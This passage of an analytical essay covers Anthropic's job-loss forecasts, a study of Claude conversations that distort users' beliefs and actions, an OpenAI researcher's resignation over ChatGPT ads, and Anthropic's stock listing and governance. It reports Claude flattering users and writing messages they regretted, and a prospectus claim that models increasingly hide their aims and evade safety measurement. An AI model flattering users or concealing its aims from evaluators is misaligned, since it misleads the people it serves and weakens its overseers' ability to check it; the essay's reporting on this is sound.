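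Alongside the framework, Anthropic pledged an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to an Associated Press story that WBOC published. The $200 million, about a month of Claude Code's revenue at its February rate, will pay for trials and evaluations of promising policies. Another $150 million will fund fellowships for people early in their careers. In an essay published the same day, Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if demand for human labour fell permanently.

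Anthropic's September growth scenarios offer a way to think about the problem but no remedy. In the model, each job is a bundle of tasks that AI may leave alone, assist with or take over, and AI can also create new tasks. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the scenarios. The mildest resembles the arrival of the internet. In the next, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, the economy grows at twice its normal rate, and knowledge workers' wages stall. In the most extreme, AI does nearly all knowledge work, growth reaches 15% a year, and unemployment rises well above the level of a typical recession. Anthropic did not say which it thought most likely.

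Jack Clark, who runs the Anthropic Institute, told NPR that very fast growth would bring in enough tax to help displaced workers in ways that are "unimaginable today". But people who lose their wages buy less, which would probably slow that growth, and the model doesn't account for this. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas also dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade, partly because automation would have to spread faster than it ever has. If they are right, the worst job losses may not happen either. The remedies would be hardest to fund if growth were moderate and job losses heavy, since governments would have many people to support and little extra revenue.

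### A warning, an advertisement or a bid for regulation

Amodei says he warns about jobs so that governments and businesses have the best chance to adapt, and denies trying to be a "prophet of doom". Many people with nothing to sell share at least some of his concern. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, urged governments to prioritise research on AI's economic effects. Anthropic's engineers expressed similar fears about their own careers.

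The warnings may also have lost the company political goodwill. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had told the truth about job displacement. A Pentagon official called his account "a total fabrication".

Amodei could be sincere but wrong. Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the rest of the economy. Someone who works where AI agents work six times as many hours as the staff could easily overestimate how soon the same will be true of an insurance office.

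The forecast is also good advertising for Anthropic, since an employer who hears that AI could do half of all junior office work can estimate roughly how much payroll it might save. Investors take Anthropic's products seriously as a threat to existing businesses. When the company released tools for sales, finance, marketing and legal work, software companies lost $300 billion in market value, according to TIME. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's emphasis on its mission "all marketing" and asked how its products and strategy reflected that mission. Amodei began his answer with the history of the scaling laws.

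Amodei's warning about jobs has serious drawbacks as marketing. Staff who expect a tool to replace them may resist using it, and frightened voters may demand limits on it. A sales department would surely prefer Cherny's prediction that a hundred times more people will make software. Anthropic can still profit from the warning, even if Amodei never meant it to sell anything.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, instead accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear mongering", as TIME quoted him. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends the rules to its own advantage. On this theory, Anthropic scares governments into passing burdensome rules that it can afford and start-ups can't. For example, if a yearly report to the government cost a hypothetical $1 million, it would take 0.04% of $2.5 billion in revenue but 10% of a start-up's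 $10 million.

Most of Anthropic's proposals on jobs don't fit this charge. Longer unemployment insurance wouldn't keep rivals out of the market, and a levy on AI use would take the most money from the companies that sell the most. Compulsory reporting and rules on the pace of displacement fit the charge better, because both could involve fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. The charge is more plausible for safety rules that require expensive tests before a model is released.

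These motives could all be present at once, so the most useful evidence would come from situations where they would lead to different behaviour. Anthropic's financial plans presumably include assumptions about how many staff its customers will replace. If those assumptions roughly match Amodei's public forecast, he probably believes it. If they are much lower, he is probably exaggerating. Sales presentations would also help, especially any that used his forecast to promise employers a smaller payroll.

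Amodei could make his sincerity easier to judge by stating how many entry-level jobs he expects to disappear, in which occupations and by what date. An honest forecaster would then revise the number if evidence, including that from his own economists, went against it. Without a fixed forecast, nobody can tell whether his shift in May and return to a darker view in June were revisions of this kind.

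Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would be easier to test by looking at what Anthropic supports in Congress. A company seeking an advantage over start-ups would oppose exempting them from reporting rules and would have little reason to support a levy that fell mainly on itself. If Anthropic backed both the exemption and a levy at a stated rate, regulatory capture would not explain its conduct well.

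Anthropic could also publish what share of its large customers use Claude to cut staff or hire fewer people, and whether its efforts to steer them away from doing so have changed that share. One large contract that it turned down or rewrote to protect jobs would be better evidence of its intentions than another essay about job losses.

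## Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, both resigned on 9 February 2026. Sharma had just published a study of how conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, values and actions. Hitzig left over advertisements in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began testing that day. Her reasons were more specific than his, so outsiders can check much more of what she said.

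### What Sharma's study measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people "disempowered". They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

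In its summary of the study, Anthropic gave the example of someone who is going through a rough patch in a relationship and asks an AI whether their partner is being manipulative. The conversation could go wrong in three ways:

| Kind of distortion | What Claude might do | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Confirm her view of her partner without question | 1 in 1,300 |
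| Value judgement | Tell her to put protecting herself ahead of talking to him, when she cares more about talking | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Write an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets | 1 in 6,000 |

A chat log rarely shows someone's deepest values, or whether her partner really is manipulative. The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such harm. They compared this to a visit to the doctor, where a patient depends on her doctor for medicine and for her understanding of her illness, so the potential exists even if the doctor treats her well.

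The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team used Clio, so no researcher read them. A small Claude model first removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation in which Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot would count as severe.

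The risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make harm more likely. They found a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and severe attachment to Claude in about one in 1,200.

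Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of their sample. To show what a small rate can mean, they applied it to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which would have 76,000 such conversations daily. This figure is not an estimate for Claude, and it counts conversations rather than people. It also assumes that the hypothetical chatbot's users would behave like Claude's.

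The severe rates are less certain than they look. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. Moderate potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 245, roughly five times as often as severe potential. If Opus wrongly rated one in twenty moderate cases as severe (a hypothetical rate), those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe total. Opus may also have missed some severe cases. The researchers warned against treating their rates as precise.

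Some users did seem to have been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

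They also looked at whether the problem was growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months.

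People had begun to discuss personal subjects more often, but this can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or the only change may have been in which conversations people rated. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have given it a thumbs down for bad code, so emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample even if they were no more common overall. The study could not separate these explanations.

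### Why the high ratings matter

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

This is a problem for any company that trains its models on people's approval. A common method is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. If people like hearing that they are right about a partner, the chatbot learns to tell them so, even if nobody at the company wants that. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already shown that giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a chatbot flatter them.

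Approval also comes too early to be a good guide. Suppose the woman in the example gives Claude a thumbs up on Tuesday for a message that ends her relationship, then regrets sending it by Saturday. The company has a record of her approval but probably not of her regret. In the study, conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values got below-average ratings, but this was to be expected because those signs were often expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

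Some of the approval may be deserved. If the woman's partner was abusive, advice to leave him could have been very useful, and Opus might still have flagged the conversation because she had let Claude decide. The researchers acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which would not always be a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues then tested one of Anthropic's preference models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The answers the preference model rated best were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Selecting answers with the model therefore neither increased the behaviour, as raw thumbs ratings might have done, nor reduced it. The prompts were artificial and the automated grading was noisy, so the test shows only that training with such a model can't be relied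 on to remove the problem.

Anthropic published the findings on its website, including the rise over time and the awkward result about ratings. It wrote that flattery had declined from one generation of Claude to the next. It also wrote that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and could miss patterns that build up over time. It suggested studying users over longer periods and teaching people to notice when they are handing over their judgement, but set no date or target for either. ICML, a major machine learning conference, later listed *Who's in Charge?* among its 2026 posters.

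### Sharma's letter

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. In a letter to colleagues, which he posted on X the day he left, he listed work on why chatbots flatter people, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and how AI assistants could "make us less human".

The letter contained little about Anthropic. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Business Today (2026) reported that he thought humanity was approaching a threshold where its wisdom would have to grow as fast as its technical power, and that he referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. He came closest to criticizing the company when he wrote that he had often watched people struggle to "let our values govern our actions",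 including at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He did not say what the pressures were, who applied them or what anyone had set aside. He also did not say that anyone had delayed or softened his study, which Anthropic had just promoted. The pressures may have been commercial, since Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $350 billion at the time. They may equally have been the deadlines and compromises of any fast-growing company.

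Sharma's letter made no specific charge that Anthropic could answer or outsiders could investigate. It is still some evidence of the pressure he described, because he had led a research team there and had no obvious reason to invent it. Pring (2026), in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says "world is in peril"*, reported that he planned to take a poetry degree, so he wasn't criticizing Anthropic on his way to another lab. About a million people saw the letter in its first 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026), but they would learn much more about what might be going wrong from his study.

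### Hitzig's case against advertising in ChatGPT

Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She explained her resignation in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), she objected to OpenAI's strategy rather than to advertising itself. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads can help pay for them.

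Hitzig had relevant experience. She and Tom Cunningham, among others, had co-written OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Her page at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, *Zoë Hitzig*, lists academic research on auctions that protect bidders' privacy, and online ads are usually sold by auction.

She argued that people had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent" by telling ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. They confided in it partly because they thought they were talking to something with no agenda of its own. Somebody who told ChatGPT in 2024 that she had no friends in her new city had little reason to think the company might one day use her chats to choose advertisements. She also argued that a system with this information could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet understands well.

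Hitzig accepted that the first advertisements would probably follow OpenAI's rules. She expected trouble later, once the company depended on the income and had a strong reason to loosen those rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, saying it had stopped keeping its early promises to users as its advertising business grew.

The pressure to drop OpenAI's rule against ads beside questions about health could grow with its advertising income. Suppose dropping the rule would raise that income by 10% (an invented figure). Keeping it would cost OpenAI $100 million a year when advertising brings in $1 billion a year, and $10 billion a year if advertising income reaches the $100 billion that OpenAI has told investors to expect by 2030. By then, managers who didn't write the rule may have to defend it.

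OpenAI could answer that its users' trust also becomes more valuable as the business grows. If people caught ChatGPT steering them towards a sponsor, many would leave, and Anthropic could offer them a chatbot without ads. This does restrain OpenAI, but only if users notice the steering. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't inspect the model's training to see whether it subtly favours one product. They would find it even harder to notice a change in which old chats the advertising system may use.

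Hitzig rejected the idea that OpenAI must choose between advertising and charging everyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reported her three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI for valuable work could pay extra, and OpenAI could spend the money on free access for everyone else.
- OpenAI could keep the ads but accept binding, independent oversight of how it uses personal data.
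- An independent trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests.

The surcharge would remove the need for ads, but it becomes less practical the longer OpenAI waits. Replacing the $3 billion a year that ads were bringing in by early December would take about 15% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Replacing $100 billion would take five times that revenue. Businesses could also avoid a surcharge by buying from a rival that didn't impose one.

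Independent oversight addresses her charge most directly, because it would stop OpenAI from changing the rules on its own. The overseers would need access to the advertising system and the power to block changes. Otherwise, oversight would be no more effective than another list of principles. A data trust would go further, and OpenAI would probably resist it most, since the company also uses conversations to improve its models.

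### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's rules for ads in January, before any appeared. OpenAI would label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell users' data to them. People could turn off personalised ads, delete the data used to choose them, or pay for a version without ads.

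According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test that began on 9 February covered adults in the United States using the free version or the cheapest subscription, which cost $8 a month. Free users could opt out of ads in return for fewer messages a day. OpenAI would not show ads to anyone it believed was under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

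A company advertising meal kits doesn't learn what anyone said to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's own system uses the conversation to decide who sees the ad. Hitzig was concerned about that use, which OpenAI had described more fully by the time she left. In January the company wrote that it would show ads based on the current conversation. By 9 February it was also using people's past chats and their responses to earlier ads, although they could switch this off.

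Advertising was a reversal for OpenAI. Olson (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that Sam Altman had called it a last resort in 2024. She estimated that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025.

### How the advertising had changed by late 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that ads were available in 89 countries. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, so reaching its 2030 target would require fortyfold growth in four years. Meta took 17 years to reach $100 billion in annual advertising revenue, according to AdExchanger.

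Ads also moved into new parts of the product. In January OpenAI had planned to put them at the bottom of answers. In October it announced, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), picture ads that would appear while ChatGPT was making an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, described this as advertising in the processing time between prompts. By the end of the month, OpenAI had introduced a wider standard format and let every advertiser try ads with several images, according to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*. OpenAI said it would keep labelling the new ads and separating them from ChatGPT's output.

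The larger change was that advertisers began sending information to OpenAI, though they still receive totals rather than conversations. OpenAI introduced a tracking pixel, a piece of code on an advertiser's website that reports whether someone bought something or signed up after responding to an ad. In October it added links to data companies that make these reports easier to send. If a woman asks ChatGPT about running shoes, clicks an ad and buys a pair, OpenAI can learn about the purchase as well as the question. None of this breaks OpenAI's promise not to sell data to advertisers, because that promise doesn't cover data OpenAI receives.

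OpenAI has also built a language model into the system that selects ads. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system interprets what a person wants over several turns of a conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. This could make ads more useful, because the system can tell whether somebody asking about tents wants to buy one or fix one. It could also detect that somebody is anxious and likely to buy, which is the sort of knowledge Hitzig feared.

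OpenAI says its system checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and keeps ads away from people at emotionally vulnerable moments (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The same announcement reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than its average for search advertising. A WeightWatchers ad beside a request for dinner recipes would not break the rule on health, which applies to the conversation and not the advertiser. But some people who ask for low-calorie recipes have eating disorders and may not mention it in that chat. To protect them, the system would have to use their past conversations, which also make the ads more persuasive.

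Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, argued in June that the company was leaving the "attention economy" behind and wanted its ads judged by whether they helped people get things done. OpenAI reported that by August most campaigns used payment per click or bidding aimed at a result such as a purchase. Compared with payment per view, these methods give OpenAI less reason to keep people talking for hours but more reason to persuade them to buy, and an advertiser can count a purchase as a success even if the customer didn't need it.

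OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It published no figures, and users can't lose trust over a practice they don't know about. Still, nobody has shown that an advertiser changed one of ChatGPT's answers or obtained a private conversation. The early ads seem to have followed the published rules, as Hitzig predicted, but her prediction that income would weaken those rules remains unproven. In the first ten months, OpenAI mostly expanded into areas the rules had left open, such as new formats and sources of data.

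Her charge can be tested again each time OpenAI changes its terms. It would be confirmed most clearly if OpenAI put ads beside conversations about health or politics, or stopped letting users turn off personalisation. Sharma's letter can't be tested this way, but his study could help test her charge. He published the instructions his team had used to classify conversations, so OpenAI could run them on ChatGPT and report how often ads are shown to people who hand their decisions to the chatbot, since those people would be the easiest to persuade.

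### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In March, Hitzig joined the new Anthropic Institute. Anthropic said her job was to connect its economic research to the training and development of its models. The post was potentially important because the Societal Impacts team had wanted more influence over products.

The timing of Hitzig's resignation invites suspicion because she quit the day after the Super Bowl, for which Anthropic had made two of its four new commercials mocking chatbot advertising. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", as Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Hitzig's essay was useful to Anthropic that week, whatever her reasons for writing it.

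But there is no evidence that she wrote it to get the job, and her argument doesn't depend on her motives. Anyone can read OpenAI's terms and see what the company uses to choose ads. Her proposed surcharge would also pay for free access without ads, which answers Altman's point about rich people. Joining a lab that had promised to carry no ads was consistent with what she had written.

Hitzig's move to Anthropic shows that she still thought it worthwhile to study AI from inside a frontier lab, though she objected to advertising as a way of earning money. The move is weaker evidence that Anthropic treats researchers better, because she had only just arrived and knew the company mostly from outside, whereas she knew her former employer well. Jan Leike had made the same move in 2024, and Sharma resigned from Anthropic while Leike was working there. A researcher's reasons for leaving one lab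 may not apply at the next, and a lab without advertising can still pressure its staff in other ways.

Labs also have a good reason to hire their rivals' critics. Hitzig's criticism of ads did not threaten Anthropic's business, because the company sold no ads. Anthropic would show more tolerance if it let her criticise its own business as sharply. She could take her understanding of ChatGPT's users to Anthropic, but not the records she would need to study how advertising affected them.

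She may not stay long, since by June Johns Hopkins listed her as an incoming assistant professor at its School of Government and Policy. There she could criticise either company without depending on it for her income, although she would probably still owe both confidentiality about what she had seen inside.

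## Anthropic's stock market listing and its break with safety researchers

Later in the month that Sharma resigned, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its safety policy. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by then some prominent safety researchers who had once considered the company an ally saw it as a threat. They were mostly worried about catastrophe. But the listing also produced legal documents on what Anthropic's directors owe the people its products affect, and who can enforce those duties.

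### The promise dropped in February

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train models with dangerous abilities unless it already had adequate safeguards, even if that meant stopping while its rivals continued. The version it published in February 2026 doesn't include that promise. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping Anthropic's model training wouldn't help anyone. He saw little sense in one-sided commitments while AI was advancing so fast and competitors were pressing ahead.

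This is the "someone else will build it" argument, applied to a pause. Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But Anthropic meant the promise for a time when models had become dangerous and stopping would be expensive, which is also when competition is likely to be fierce. If the argument is sound now, the promise was never worth much, yet Anthropic enjoyed goodwill from it for more than two years.

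Anthropic reasons similarly about other costly steps. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow its frontier research only if the whole industry did. It attaches the same condition to its support for limits on how fast firms may replace workers. Each position is defensible, but together they let Anthropic avoid its most expensive commitments until rivals or governments act.

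Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports aren't timed to model releases and can't block them. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the policy from inside Anthropic, counted this as an advantage, and staff may well write more frankly when a launch doesn't depend on their conclusions. But the reports replaced a check that could block a release.

The old gate covered only catastrophic risks, so researchers who study loneliness or job loss didn't lose a protection. But they saw how a strict gate fares once it becomes expensive to keep. A rule against releasing a chatbot that makes people dependent would face the same objection, because those people could use a rival's chatbot instead.

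### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), the colleagues who publicly shared his fear included Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

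Dario Amodei was less direct. In a television interview that month, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, recounts that Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account of his concerns almost immediately. Soares is hostile to Amodei, but Coxon knew what his own concerns were. A chief executive could describe an awkward study just as inaccurately, and an author who worked for him might find it harder to correct him.

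The company had also grown from more than 2,000 staff in December 2025 to more than 5,000 by its listing, so most of them had probably been there for less than a year. Many early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The field is divided, however, and Hubinger and others who share the fear still think Anthropic is a good place to work on it.

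### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. It released the public version on 26 October. A prospectus is supposed to warn buyers about anything that could lose them money, and Nolan reported that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's covered such risks.

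The best-known warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern Anthropic acknowledged that people within the company share. It also described more ordinary harms, including job losses, phishing and other cybercrime, and surveillance by authoritarian governments. It said the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic mentioned this as a problem for its business, but victims and taxpayers would have to bear any losses that the company and its insurers couldn't cover.

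Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models misbehaved, they could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the next generation of models. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, so the company's ability to measure how well they behave "may decline".

Social-risk research could have the same problem, because Clio and Sharma's study both relied on Claude to judge conversations with Claude. If a future model tended to miss its own flattery, such a study could report that flattery had fallen when it hadn't. Both teams compared a sample of the model's ratings with human ratings, a check that becomes more important as models do more of the research.

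Anthropic nevertheless intends to go further. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as its core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the prospectus gave investors a milder account than Anthropic's staff would, playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible.

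Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Meta's lawyers had the same worry about internal research on teenagers. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has stopped a study for this reason, but its lawyers have reason to consider the risk of litigation when they read the next unwelcome one.

### What the directors must do, and who can enforce it

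The directors of an ordinary company can get into legal trouble if they turn down a very profitable deal for the public's sake. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said Musk was offering so much money that refusing could have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

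Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. This gives them more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation. If a study found that a more affectionate Claude would raise subscriptions and make some users dependent, the board could reject that version without wronging its shareholders.

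The board could also approve it. Under Delaware corporate law, directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and don't strike a balance that no sensible person would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a personal interest. The duty therefore lets directors give the public's interests considerable weight, but requires them to do very little for the public.

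Few people can enforce this balance, because Delaware lets shareholders sue over it only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. A charity or a union's pension fund could buy that much and sue. A translator who lost her job to Claude could not sue under this rule unless she and other plaintiffs together owned enough shares, though other laws might help her.

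Few public benefit corporations are listed on the stock market, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Anthropic's stated purpose has become vaguer. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's founding documents and found that its stated purpose in 2021 was AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with "the long term benefit of humanity". The newer phrase can include everything in the old one, but keeping the word "social" in the charter would have made it easier for a shareholder to argue that Anthropic had neglected its effect on social life.

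### The founders' share and the trust

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains what each one does:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
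| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The trust chooses at least four of the board's seven directors, and the founders choose the rest through their single Class F share. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model until a study of its users was finished, they could outvote the founders' directors. But the trust has no vote on other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees may know the risks better than anyone, but many also own shares that could lose value if a model is delayed.

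The founders keep their control even as they give away their wealth. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could donate 98% of her shares and still help decide the Class F vote. The Class F share disappears only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its vote follows the public's. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave, but that may take decades.

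This arrangement benefits the researchers because public shareholders can't force Anthropic to close the Societal Impacts team, even if they all vote to do so. If the company cuts such research after its listing, its founders won't be able to say that public shareholders outvoted them.

Investors can still influence Anthropic through its need for money. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take about 12 years to bring in that much. It therefore has to keep growing or keep persuading people to lend it money or buy its shares.

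The founders also have large fortunes at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, worth about $21 billion at its listing valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledges are good evidence that the founders care about more than money, but even a founder who gives nearly everything away may want the shares to be worth more in order to give more.

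The trustees have no shares. Anthropic describes the trust in its prospectus as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its four members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, an economist (Ben Bernanke) and an astrophysicist. Bernanke is well placed to judge research on jobs, but none of the four became known for work in AI safety or psychology. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

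One of the trust's five seats became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nobody has suggested that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But trustees who might later want a senior job at Anthropic are less independent than trustees who could never take such a job. A waiting period between the two posts would remove this doubt.

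The trust can also ask outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. He would have asked for a review of at least the next one.

### The Public Benefit Report

Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have served the public. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for judging them. Anthropic plans to publish its report every year, and in 2026 it set itself five goals, which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page defines roughly as follows:

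- Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- AI developers everywhere follow safe practices, and the law enforces them.
- Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
- AI brings unprecedented growth that lets every person pursue a good life.
- AI's benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere.

As worded, these goals describe an end state and include no figures or dates. They also fit social risk poorly. Loneliness, lost skills or a stalled career may be serious for the person affected without being the "severe, irreversible harms" in the first goal. The fourth goal would cover them, but it treats well-being as a result of growth, so a company could make progress towards it by selling more AI, including to people its product was making lonelier.

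Anthropic assesses its own progress on each goal, and the trust adds a two-page commentary at the end. The commentary gives readers a second view from people with no money at stake. But Anthropic set the goals and chose the evidence, and the trust meets regularly with the company's leaders, so it is a poor substitute for an outside auditor.

In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises "an honest accounting" and gives examples of what Claude has done. One clear result is that the World Health Organization's Africa office can now produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Her claim that security staff used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software is harder to judge, because finding a flaw protects people only if somebody fixes it. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and counted 217 marked as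 fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Amodei's count and VulnCheck's may not cover the same flaws, but the number fixed would be a better measure of public benefit than the number found.

The prospectus is much gloomier than this foreword, probably largely for legal reasons. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus left out an important risk, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Someone harmed by Claude would be much less likely to win a lawsuit over the Public Benefit Report's failure to mention people like her.

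The fifth goal also has funding. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and Anthropic says the board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the fund helps people who lose their jobs, it will have more to give when Anthropic sells more of the software that replaces them. That is better than having nothing to give, but a study that led to lower sales would also shrink the fund.

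### A second prospectus for everyone else

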